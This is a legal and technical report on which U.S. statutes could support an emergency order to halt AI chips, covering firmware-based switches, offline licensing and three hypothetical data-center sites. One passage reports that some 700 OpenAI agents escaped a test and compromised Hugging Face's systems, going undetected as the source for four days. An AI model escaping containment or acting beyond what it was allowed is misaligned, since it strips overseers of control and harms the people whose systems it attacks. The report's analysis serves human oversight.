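# United States legal authorities for ordering an emergency halt of AI chips

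## What an order to halt AI chips has to accomplish

No U.S. federal statute expressly authorizes the government to order AI chips switched off. In an emergency, officials would have to base such an order on a law that Congress passed for another purpose. The main candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers transactions and property with a foreign element; the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA); the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct parts of private industry for national defense; and Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which contains emergency powers over wire and radio.

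Newer AI law does little to fill the gap. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compared forty AI-governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. The one American instrument among the seven is a California transparency law. The gap became a practical matter in 2026. In June, an export-control order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July, as Perez recounts, some 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) got out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes this kind of tracing among the needs of an emergency shutdown, and warns that finding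 the hardware on which a rogue system runs may prove "effectively impossible".

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100, and developers link thousands of them to train a single large model. The vendor designs and supports the chips, the operator runs them in a data center, and the customer rents computing time on them. A halt order is a legal requirement from the government that chips stop working. A halt command is the technical signal or action that stops them. After the government issues a halt order, the chips keep running until someone who can issue a halt command does so.

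### Who can stop a chip today

Operators have the most direct control because their staff can end a customer's jobs, close the account or power down the machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty mechanisms by engineering readiness and listed denying cloud access among those that work now, since cloud companies already routinely suspend accounts. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company that runs its own chips has no cloud provider to cut it off.

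An order could also halt AI chips by cutting their power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging a data center from both its primary and its backup supply. Large data centers have batteries and generators, so they may keep running if a utility cuts off only the grid supply. Unplugging a data center also stops everything else in the building, so the paper considers disconnecting only chosen servers and using cameras, inspections or readings of power draw to prove that the chips are off.

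A network carrier can disconnect a site. This shuts out remote customers and may contain a system that is attacking others, but it does not stop a training job that needs nothing from outside. Disconnecting the site could also hinder a halt, because a halt command sent over the internet cannot then reach it.

The vendor's control depends on digitally signed firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads as it starts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which describes a security device that checks the firmware before the GPU may boot from it. The brief also lists protection against a return to older versions and a means of revoking keys. As long as those protections hold, only the holder of Nvidia's signing key can produce new firmware that the chip will accept. But somebody at the data center ordinarily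 has to install the update and restart the machine, and an operator who objects can leave the old firmware in place. Drivers and paid software licenses give the vendor even less leverage, because it can withhold the next version but the version already on the machine generally keeps working.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia denies that it holds any remote switch beyond this. In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in a company blog post, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hostile actors can look for, and that the same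 GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He accepts optional software that the user controls.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since its audience included Chinese customers, but the engineering point holds whatever the motive. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, favor controls inside the chip, yet they list a single point of failure among the faults of a full-chip shutdown. The statement does not address Nvidia's ability to sign firmware, and a government looking for a way to halt chips would probably start there.

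In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers can choose to install, and it has since made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server reports power use, temperature, faults and configuration. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also performs attestation, in which the chip signs a measurement of its own state and an Nvidia service compares that measurement with the expected value. According to Nvidia, the program only reads data and does not change the host. As Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Nvidia can therefore notice chips in a forbidden country but has no technical means of turning them off.

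Enrollment is becoming less voluntary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must join if they want official partner status. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to supply location information for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that the tool then covered just over 100,000 GPUs. One very large data center holds that many. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had disclosed no penalty for refusing. Fleet Intelligence would therefore help carry out a halt order by locating chips, but it would not help stop them.

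### Proposed switches

Offline licensing is the design closest to a true remote switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the license to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another license.

Petrie's 2024 version would work through firmware. A regulator signs each license, a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is new and meant for that chip, marks it as used and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, and he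 thought existing chips might support the scheme within a year. He left open whether the government could compel owners of chips already sold to install the update. If it could not, he suggested requiring the update for favorable treatment on future purchases or for warranty coverage.

A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), builds the check into the chip itself. Thousands of tiny security blocks would be spread across each chip, each controlling an essential operation. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number and sends it out, and its part of the chip does nothing until the block receives a license signed for that number. Ten thousand such blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because no one can reliably deliver an "off" signal to chips that are shielded,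 offline or in an unknown place.

That choice changes the legal problem as well as the technical one. With a deadman's switch, whoever issues the licenses halts the chips by declining to sign, and governments routinely refuse licenses. However, Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough to survive a broken connection, for example days, so a refusal would take days to stop the chips.

Ma and Forzani propose slowing chips instead of stopping them. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU, cutting certain memory resources to one eighth reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI workloads. Nobody has yet put these controls into a commercial chip. Ansari lists off-switches and remote disablement among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough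 chips. An emergency order in the near future would therefore apply to chips that have no built-in off-switch.

### Three kinds of command

A transaction ban forbids deals such as sales, exports, payments, rentals and support contracts. It is the most familiar tool of sanctions and trade law, but it can stop chips that are already running only if their use depends on an ongoing deal. A ban on rentals would end a foreign company's use of chips if it rents computing time by the month, but a ban on future sales would not stop a company from running chips it already owns and has paid for.

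A use ban forbids the operator to run the equipment, much as an aviation regulator grounds an aircraft. The operator still has to shut the machines down, but it chooses how and already has the means to do so.

A compelled act goes further, because the government instructs a company to do something it would not otherwise do, such as writing firmware that disables a chip, signing it and sending it to a data center that belongs to someone else. This is the hardest of the commands to ground in statute, partly because trade and emergency laws mostly let officials prohibit, block, license or regulate. Reading "regulate" to include making a company build and sign a product would stretch the word considerably, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has asked for clear authorization when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The DPA is a partial exception, since it lets the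 government require a company to accept and fill an order.

Requiring the vendor to disable chips raises further legal problems, because the vendor may have broken no rule and no longer owns the chips. It would want protection from its customers' claims and possibly from computer-crime law. It may also lack the tool to disable them, in which case the order would require it to build one. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* likened Nvidia's stance to Apple's dispute with the FBI after the San Bernardino shooting. In 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way in, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

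In practice, a fine can punish a vendor for refusing to send a halt command, but the chips keep running during the legal dispute.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization expressly provides for emergency shutdowns. Perez explains that the head of any central agency can require developers, providers and users to activate one to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and that they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. Still, a Korean official would not have to argue that a power worded in other terms covers a shutdown.

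### Where the power to command comes from

A President or an agency needs legal authority to give orders to a private company, and that authority normally comes from an act of Congress. (How much a President could order under the Constitution alone is disputed.) The statute names the official who holds the power, the facts that official must find before using it, the actions the official may then take and the penalties for disobedience. When Congress gives the power to the President, the President usually delegates it by executive order to a department, which writes regulations and lets one of its offices sign individual orders.

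The chain of legal authority appears in the formal citations at the start of federal rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025 and abandoned it that May. For one of its parts, the rule cited ECRA, IEEPA and other statutes, five executive orders, and a presidential notice from November 2024. One of the five orders declared a national emergency over weapons of mass destruction in 1994, and the notice extended that emergency for another year.

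Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President declares an emergency by proclamation, sends the proclamation to Congress, publishes it, and must specify the statutes he means to use. The emergency need not involve anything sudden, and it can last for decades if he renews it each year. Declaring it lets him use powers that Congress has already written into those statutes but adds no new ones, so it does not authorize switching off a chip unless one of those statutes covers that. The President needs a declaration to use IEEPA, but not to use ECRA or the DPA's main powers.

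Serving an order can be quick. Officials can send it directly to the company, as BIS does with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one firm that a specified transaction now needs a license. For rules that apply to everyone, publication in the Federal Register counts as notice. Enforcement is slower. Depending on the statute, the government can seek fines, take away export privileges, prosecute willful violations, or ask a federal court for an injunction, enforceable through contempt penalties. These measures all work by penalizing refusal. If the operator still refuses, someone has to go to the building, and entering it or seizing the machines requires separate legal authority.

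### Three sites and five questions

The differences between the statutes are easiest to see when the statutes are applied to particular machines. Three hypothetical sites each hold 100,000 accelerators. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, as an H100 can, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts per site.

| | Location | Who owns and uses the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | Virginia | American owner, operator and customers |
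| Site B | United States | A foreign company owns the site, or rents its computing time from an American owner |
| Site C | Malaysia | A company in Malaysia owns the chips, which are American-designed exports |

Site A is the easiest to reach physically but the most awkward legally. American courts have jurisdiction over everyone who could stop the chips, but sanctions law and export control both depend on a foreign element, and the site has none. Site B has one, but its two versions may call for different orders. Ending a rental removes one customer but leaves the owner free to rent the chips to another.

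At Site C, the United States can command the American vendor but has little direct power over the owner, the utility or the landlord. Its recent measures mostly affect chips that have not yet arrived. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued May 31, 2026, confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a listed group of countries that includes China, wherever the firm itself is located. That November, after new license rules for several Southeast Asian countries, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbors, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Dnews. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reported that an interim rule of November 16 targeted Chinese companies'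 remote access to chips in overseas data centers. Such a rule can take a customer away from Site C, but it does not turn the machines off. Local parties can do more. In April 2026, the landlord of a Malaysian data center ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, which it denies. Tom's Hardware put the capacity involved at 68.4 megawatts, close to Site C's total.

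Whether a given law could support a halt order at any of these places depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What triggers the power? It may take a declared emergency, a finding about a foreign threat, or only an agency's judgment that a license should be required.
2. Who signs? A power that only the President can use is harder to exercise at short notice than one that an office in the Commerce Department uses every week.
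3. Whom does it reach? A law may bind the vendor and miss the operator, or bind Americans and miss the owner in Malaysia.
4. What can it command: a transaction ban, a use ban or a compelled act?
5. How fast does it bind? An order may take effect on delivery, or only after publication, a waiting period or a court's approval.

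## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA is the law behind most American sanctions. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) describes it as an offshoot of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law. Presidents mostly use IEEPA to freeze assets and to forbid trade with hostile governments, terrorists and criminals. Its wording is unusually promising for a halt order because it mentions the "use" of property and lets the President compel as well as prohibit. But the law requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, and an American AI system running on American-owned chips may involve neither.

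### The declaration

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the President can use the Act's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. He could not, for example, use the Iran emergency, in effect since 1979, to stop a dangerous AI system.

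A new declaration can take effect quickly, because one executive order can declare the emergency and impose the restrictions. Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, did both on August 26, 2026. The President does not need Congress's approval, but he must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately on the threat, the powers he is using, the reasons for using them and the countries affected. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

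### When an AI system is a foreign threat

The Act would plainly cover some AI emergencies, such as a foreign government stealing an American model and running it at Site C, or foreign hackers taking over a data center in Virginia. It would be much harder to apply to a misaligned American system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If an American company trained the system in Virginia and it began attacking other computers from there, the threat would have originated in the United States, no matter how much damage it did abroad.

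The government would have a weak argument if it relied on the chips having been made in Taiwan, because their origin would have nothing to do with the danger. It would have a better argument if the system had copied itself to foreign servers and was attacking from them, since a substantial part of the threat would then come from outside the country.

At the start of an emergency, officials may not know whether the threat is foreign. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, four days passed before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. During those days, a President could in good faith have suspected a foreign attack. After that, he would have needed another reason to keep an order under the Act in force.

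It is uncertain whether a court would intervene. In the litigation that ended with the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency at all. But in 2025 the trade court that first heard part of the dispute enforced the requirement that a measure "deal with" the threat, finding that tariffs meant to put pressure on foreign governments did not deal with drug trafficking. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds. A halt order would meet the "deal with" requirement more easily than the tariffs did, because it would act directly on the machines causing the danger.

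### What the verbs cover

Section 1702, titled *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code, lets the President investigate, regulate, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit various dealings with property. The President may also "direct and compel" these dealings, or block them during an investigation. The dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property, and "exercising any right, power, or privilege" over it. In *Learning Resources*, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the statute, which makes 99 possible actions.

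Prohibiting the use of chips is one of the 99 actions the Act authorizes, so the government would not have to argue that "regulate" includes switching something off, as it might under another law. It could also require anyone running the chips to hold a license that expires every few days. If the chips had the offline licensing that Petrie proposed, the government could stop them by withholding both the legal license and the technical license they need to run.

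The power to block property during an investigation may be the most useful in an emergency, because it lets the government freeze property before establishing all the facts. Congress added this power in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. That December, the Treasury Department used it to freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois. A similar order could stop the use of chips while investigators worked out who controlled them.

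The power to "direct and compel" lets the government require action as well as prohibit it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets under the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The banks, however, already held the money and knew how to move it. An order telling a data-center operator to shut down foreign-owned machines would be comparable.

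An order to Nvidia would be harder to defend. Nvidia's signing key arguably gives it a "power" over every chip that accepts its firmware, including foreign-owned chips, so the President could claim to be directing Nvidia to exercise that power. This might cover signing and sending an existing file. Writing new firmware is different because Nvidia would be working on its own code, in which foreigners may have no interest. The government could reply that the authority to compel a result includes the authority to compel the work needed to produce it, but the holding in *Dames & Moore* does not extend to that.

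In Dames & Moore v. Regan, the Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorize President Reagan to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims. Presidents have no comparable history of switching off private computers, so IEEPA's text would probably have to authorize a halt order.

IEEPA could also help officials find the chips. The President may require anyone to supply records and sworn reports about foreign interests in property. He could therefore make Nvidia and the cloud companies disclose where chips are and who rents them, even if the companies had no way to stop the chips.

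### The foreign interest in the property

All 99 actions concern property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". The Treasury's sanctions regulations define this as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and they count contracts and services as property. A foreign company that owns Site B clearly has an interest in the chips. A foreign company that only rents computing time there has an interest in its contract, but that interest may not extend to the servers.

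The difference affects how officials should write the order. Canceling the rental would end the foreign interest, while freezing the contract would preserve it and let officials argue that nobody may use the reserved machines without a license. The owner would answer that the government has frozen the customer's rights, not the owner's equipment.

Courts have sometimes accepted indirect foreign interests in property. Global Relief argued that it was an American corporation and that no foreigner owned its money. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2002, reasoning that who benefits from property matters more than who holds legal title, and that the charity held its funds for use abroad. But in 1992 another appeals court refused to let the government freeze money that an American exporter had received under a letter of credit from an Iraqi buyer, because Iraq no longer had an interest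 in it.

Foreign shareholders are a weak basis for using IEEPA to reach an American company's chips, because shareholders do not ordinarily own the corporation's property. The Treasury does freeze the property of companies in which sanctioned persons own at least half, but a few foreign investors in a public company fall far below that threshold. If any foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large American business, and the foreign-interest requirement would exclude very little.

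A foreign lender could have a much stronger claim to an interest in the chips. Cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars against their GPUs, and a bank that takes chips as collateral acquires a legal interest in them. If a foreign bank held a lien on the chips at Site A, they might literally be property in which a foreign national has an interest, even if the owner and customers were American. A court might still doubt that Congress meant an ordinary loan to bring a domestic data center under sanctions law.

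Stolen passwords probably give a foreign intruder no property interest in the machines, though they can be evidence of a foreign threat. The government could freeze the intruder's accounts or forbid Americans to deal with him, but neither step would let it stop an American owner's chips unless it found another foreign interest in the chips.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, citing emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined its binding parts.

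The government relied on the power to "regulate" importation. Roberts accepted that the word is broad, but the government could not name another statute in which "regulate" includes the power to tax. He argued that if the word meant as much as the dissent claimed, Congress would not have needed the other eight verbs. None of those verbs lets the President raise revenue, and no President before Trump had read the Act to allow tariffs. Reading "regulate" to include taxation would also have let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. The Court declined to define the other limits of the power to regulate imports.

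Six justices agreed on that reading but split over the major questions doctrine, the rule that a claim of vast power needs clear authorization from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in applying the doctrine, so that part of his opinion does not bind later courts. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, warning that emergencies can become a pretext for taking power from Congress. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to defeat the tariffs.

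Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that President Nixon had relied on the same words in the 1917 Act to defend his own tariffs. He also said the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that Congress deliberately writes such laws broadly because nobody can predict what a President will face abroad. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not recognize it. He called the doctrine's future in that area an open question.

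The majority's close reading of IEEPA's nine verbs in the tariff ruling would help the government defend a halt order at Site B. The tariffs failed because IEEPA does not list that kind of power, but it plainly lists the power to ban the use of foreign-owned property.

It would weaken the government's case at Site A. Roberts described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that trains a model in Virginia for American customers is neither a foreign actor nor a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing separately, relied on the congressional reports behind the Act, which describe a power to freeze or control property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved".

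More justices might also apply the major questions doctrine there. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have applied it in domestic cases, and their objection in *Learning Resources* depended on the case involving foreign affairs. If they saw a halt at Site A as a domestic measure, as many as six justices could demand clear authorization, and IEEPA does not mention computers. The scale of the order would matter too. Roberts compared the tariffs with earlier cases whose stakes ranged from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in student loans. An order covering one data center would be easier to defend than one covering every AI chip in the country.

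An order to write disabling firmware would be legally vulnerable wherever the chips were located, because no President is known to have used the Act to make a company build a tool for disabling its customers' machines. In the IEEPA tariff case, the majority treated the lack of any earlier tariff under the Act as strong evidence that the power to impose one did not exist.

### Information and the TikTok cases

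Even where IEEPA applies, it does not let the President "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit trade in information. This exception is called the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman, its sponsor. Congress adopted it in 1988 for items such as books, films and records, and in 1994 extended it to any format or means of transmission. A separate exception protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

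Both exceptions became relevant in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps. The Commerce Department told app stores to stop distributing TikTok. It also planned to forbid American companies from hosting TikTok's data or carrying its traffic, which is close to a halt order aimed at infrastructure.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban in September, hours before it was due to begin, and blocked the remaining measures in December. He rejected the government's argument that it was only regulating business deals, because the bans would stop Americans from exchanging videos and messages with people abroad. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania also ruled for a group of TikTok creators under the Berman Amendment. Judge Laurel Beeler in California blocked the WeChat ban on different grounds, because it raised serious First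 Amendment questions, especially for Chinese Americans with no real substitute for the app.

President Biden revoked the orders in 2021, before any appeals court had reviewed the 2020 TikTok rulings, so those rulings do not bind other courts. Congress passed a law specifically for TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A cloud company could still cite the 2020 rulings to challenge a halt order.

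That argument would be strongest for chips that run a public chatbot. Switching them off would stop foreign users from receiving text and images from the United States, so a judge could call the order an indirect ban on exporting information. The argument would be weaker for a training run, which may exchange nothing with anyone abroad. The government could also argue that its order targeted dangerous computation regardless of content, and that almost every server handles information. If handling information were enough for an exemption, IEEPA could hardly reach computers at all.

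The government might cite a company's contracts with foreign users as the foreign interest it needs, while the company might cite the same contracts as proof that the order restricts information.

A company that had published its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, could argue that they are informational materials, just as a book is. The Berman Amendment does not protect exports that the government controls for certain nonproliferation or antiterrorism reasons, and this exception might cover dangerous weights. But the amendment defines those controls by reference to two sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a company could dispute whether the exception still applies.

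### Technology from foreign adversaries

The government has a standing IEEPA program for foreign technology. In Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over information technology supplied by "foreign adversaries". The order bars acquiring, importing, installing or using such technology if the transaction involves a foreign interest and the Secretary of Commerce finds an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. Under its rules, the department normally makes an initial decision, lets the companies respond and then makes a final decision.

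Commerce issued its first ban under this program in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. From July 20, Kaspersky could not make new sales in the United States. From September 29, it could no longer send updates to American customers or run the network through which its products shared threat information. Customers could legally keep using the software at their own risk.

The Kaspersky ban shows that the government can use IEEPA to stop a vendor from updating a product that customers already have. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, because it stops recognizing new threats. AI chips do not depend on updates in the same way, so a similar order against a chip vendor would leave existing chips running for months or years.

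Kaspersky's next step was closer to a halt command. In September 2024 its software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program, which surprised some of them. Kaspersky made the switch on its own, without an order from Commerce, but the episode shows how much a vendor that controls automatic updates can change on other people's machines. Nvidia does not have that kind of control over data-center firmware.

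The program also covers only suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, and Nvidia is an American company. It could reach a Chinese company's AI chips or cloud service in the United States, and perhaps a Chinese model running on American servers. The usual notice and response would make it slow in an emergency unless Commerce had already prepared the case.

### Equipment already installed

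Executive Order 14420 goes further than the Kaspersky ban because it covers the continued use of equipment that Americans have already bought and installed. It concerns the bulk-power system, meaning power plants and high-voltage transmission. President Trump found that foreign-made equipment might contain hidden remote access, and that the growth of AI and data centers had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity.

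The order lets the Secretary of Energy ban certain new purchases from suppliers linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo or sanctions regime, people and companies under their control, and others that the Secretary adds. The Secretary can also set conditions on the use, operation, maintenance or updating of equipment already in place, and can require the owner to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it.

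He must first find both a link to a covered entity and a serious risk, such as sabotage. Before ordering a disconnection, he must consider reliability, safety, whether secure replacements exist and whether essential service would continue. He may phase in the requirement.

The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the order as a significant expansion of Executive Order 13920 of 2020, which dealt with the same industry. The new order lets the Secretary require that risky equipment already in use be isolated or replaced, whereas the earlier one asked only for recommendations on how to do so. Phillips, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Order Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*, calculate that the Energy Department's rules are due by December 24, 2026. They think the department may be able to restrict or unwind a transaction before then if it makes the required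 findings.

Executive Order 13920, the 2020 order on bulk-power equipment, is the closest existing model for an IEEPA halt order. A President could replace "bulk-power system electric equipment" with "AI accelerators" and keep much of its structure. But the order's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. Its ban on new purchases expressly requires a foreign interest in the property. The paragraph on installed equipment does not repeat this requirement, but IEEPA still imposes it. If an American utility has paid in full for a Chinese transformer, the government would have to explain what interest the manufacturer still has. A maintenance contract or remote-access service might be enough, but the place of manufacture alone probably would not be.

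The order does not currently cover AI chips. It could cover some high-voltage equipment that supplies a large data center, so disconnecting that equipment might incidentally take the data center off the grid. But the Secretary could not order a transformer disconnected as a pretext for stopping an AI system, because IEEPA allows action only against the threat the President has declared.

### Confiscation and penalties

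A freeze stops people from using property, but the owner keeps title. IEEPA lets the government take title only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or when a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attack. Congress added this power in 2001, and President George W. Bush used it on March 20, 2003, the day the Iraq war began, to confiscate frozen Iraqi government funds in the United States.

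If the foreign owner of Site B had helped with such an attack, the government could take the chips and shut them down as their new owner. Whether a cyberattack would count is untested. The government could not use this power in response to an accident involving an American AI system, or to take chips that an American company owns, even if a foreign attacker had taken control of them.

For ordinary violations, the U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government raises the $250,000 figure for inflation, and in 2025 it was $377,700. A willful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

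The penalty formula works better against companies that rent out chips than against owners who use their own. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would earn $4.8 million a day, so a cloud company that defied the order for one day could face a penalty of $9.6 million. A company training its own model has no rental transaction to double, so the government might have to rely on the fixed penalty for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of the site, and on the threat of prosecution. The Act also protects anyone who follows an order in good faith from liability for doing so.

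### IEEPA at the three sites

| | Foreign interest | Transaction ban | Use ban | Compelled act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | None, unless a lender or another party supplies one | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Site B, foreign owner | Clear | Strong | Strong | Strong against the operator, doubtful for new firmware |
| Site B, foreign renter | Clear in the contract, disputed in the chips | Strong | Arguable for the rented machines | Arguable against the operator, doubtful for new firmware |
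| Site C | Clear | Strong against American companies | Little direct power over the owner | Arguable against the vendor, doubtful for new firmware |

These ratings assume a foreign threat. If the danger came entirely from an American system, the President could not properly invoke IEEPA at any of the sites, even where a foreigner owned the chips.

IEEPA is therefore least useful at Site A. A foreign attack on the data center would meet the threat requirement but would not give the attacker an interest in the chips. The government would have to find a foreign loan, lease or contract connected to the chips, and even then it would face the Berman Amendment and perhaps the major questions doctrine.

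At Site B, the President could sign an order blocking the foreign company's property, and the order would bind the American operator as soon as officials delivered it. If the foreign company owns the chips, the order could keep them off during the investigation. If the company only rents time on the chips, the government could stop its use immediately but would have more difficulty preventing the owner from running them for someone else.

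IEEPA applies to dealings "by any person, or with respect to any property" subject to American jurisdiction. Site C's chips are in Malaysia, but Nvidia is in California, so the Act covers its dealings with these foreign-owned chips. The President could forbid American companies to support, supply or finance the site. He could also put its owner on the sanctions list, which would make many foreign banks reluctant to deal with it. If Nvidia had a usable halt command, he could at least argue that the Act lets him compel the company to send it. With present chips, Nvidia would have to deliver signed firmware to the Malaysian operator, who could decline to install it.

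## Export control law applied to chips already sold

Export control is among the quickest authorities to use, because it needs no declared emergency and BIS already issues and refuses licenses routinely. But export control mainly regulates the movement of goods and technology, so once a chip is installed, its owner can ordinarily run it without US government permission.

### What ECRA and the EAR control

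*Title 50—War and National Defense § 4811* and § 4812 set out the policy and scope of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The President must control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether a US or foreign person moves them. The President must also control US persons' activities anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, a few related projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

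The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 736*, people may carry out transactions covered by the EAR without a license unless the regulations require one. Ten general prohibitions describe the conduct that requires a license or breaks the rules.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Export Administration Regulations also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because their "foreign-direct product"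 rules apply to foreign goods that depend on certain American technology.

Running an installed chip normally fits none of these definitions. A Malaysian company that bought H100s to train models, and is still doing so, has not moved them or changed their use. Running chips in Virginia cannot be an in-country transfer, because those happen only abroad. A foreign engineer can use a chip in Virginia without learning how Nvidia designed it, so ordinary use is not a deemed export either.

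If the Malaysian company sold its chips to another company in Malaysia, that would be an in-country transfer. The law is less clear about renting them to a new customer, because the company would keep the chips and could argue that the end user had not changed. In May 2025 BIS warned that a foreign cloud company may need a license if its chips will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of customers based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A cloud company that ignored this requirement would violate export controls, but its chips would keep running.

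ECRA's stated purposes also limit its use. They include keeping items out of activities "undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That wording fits hackers using Site C, but it fits poorly when an AI system attacks a power grid against its owner's wishes, because nobody undertook the activity to cause disruption.

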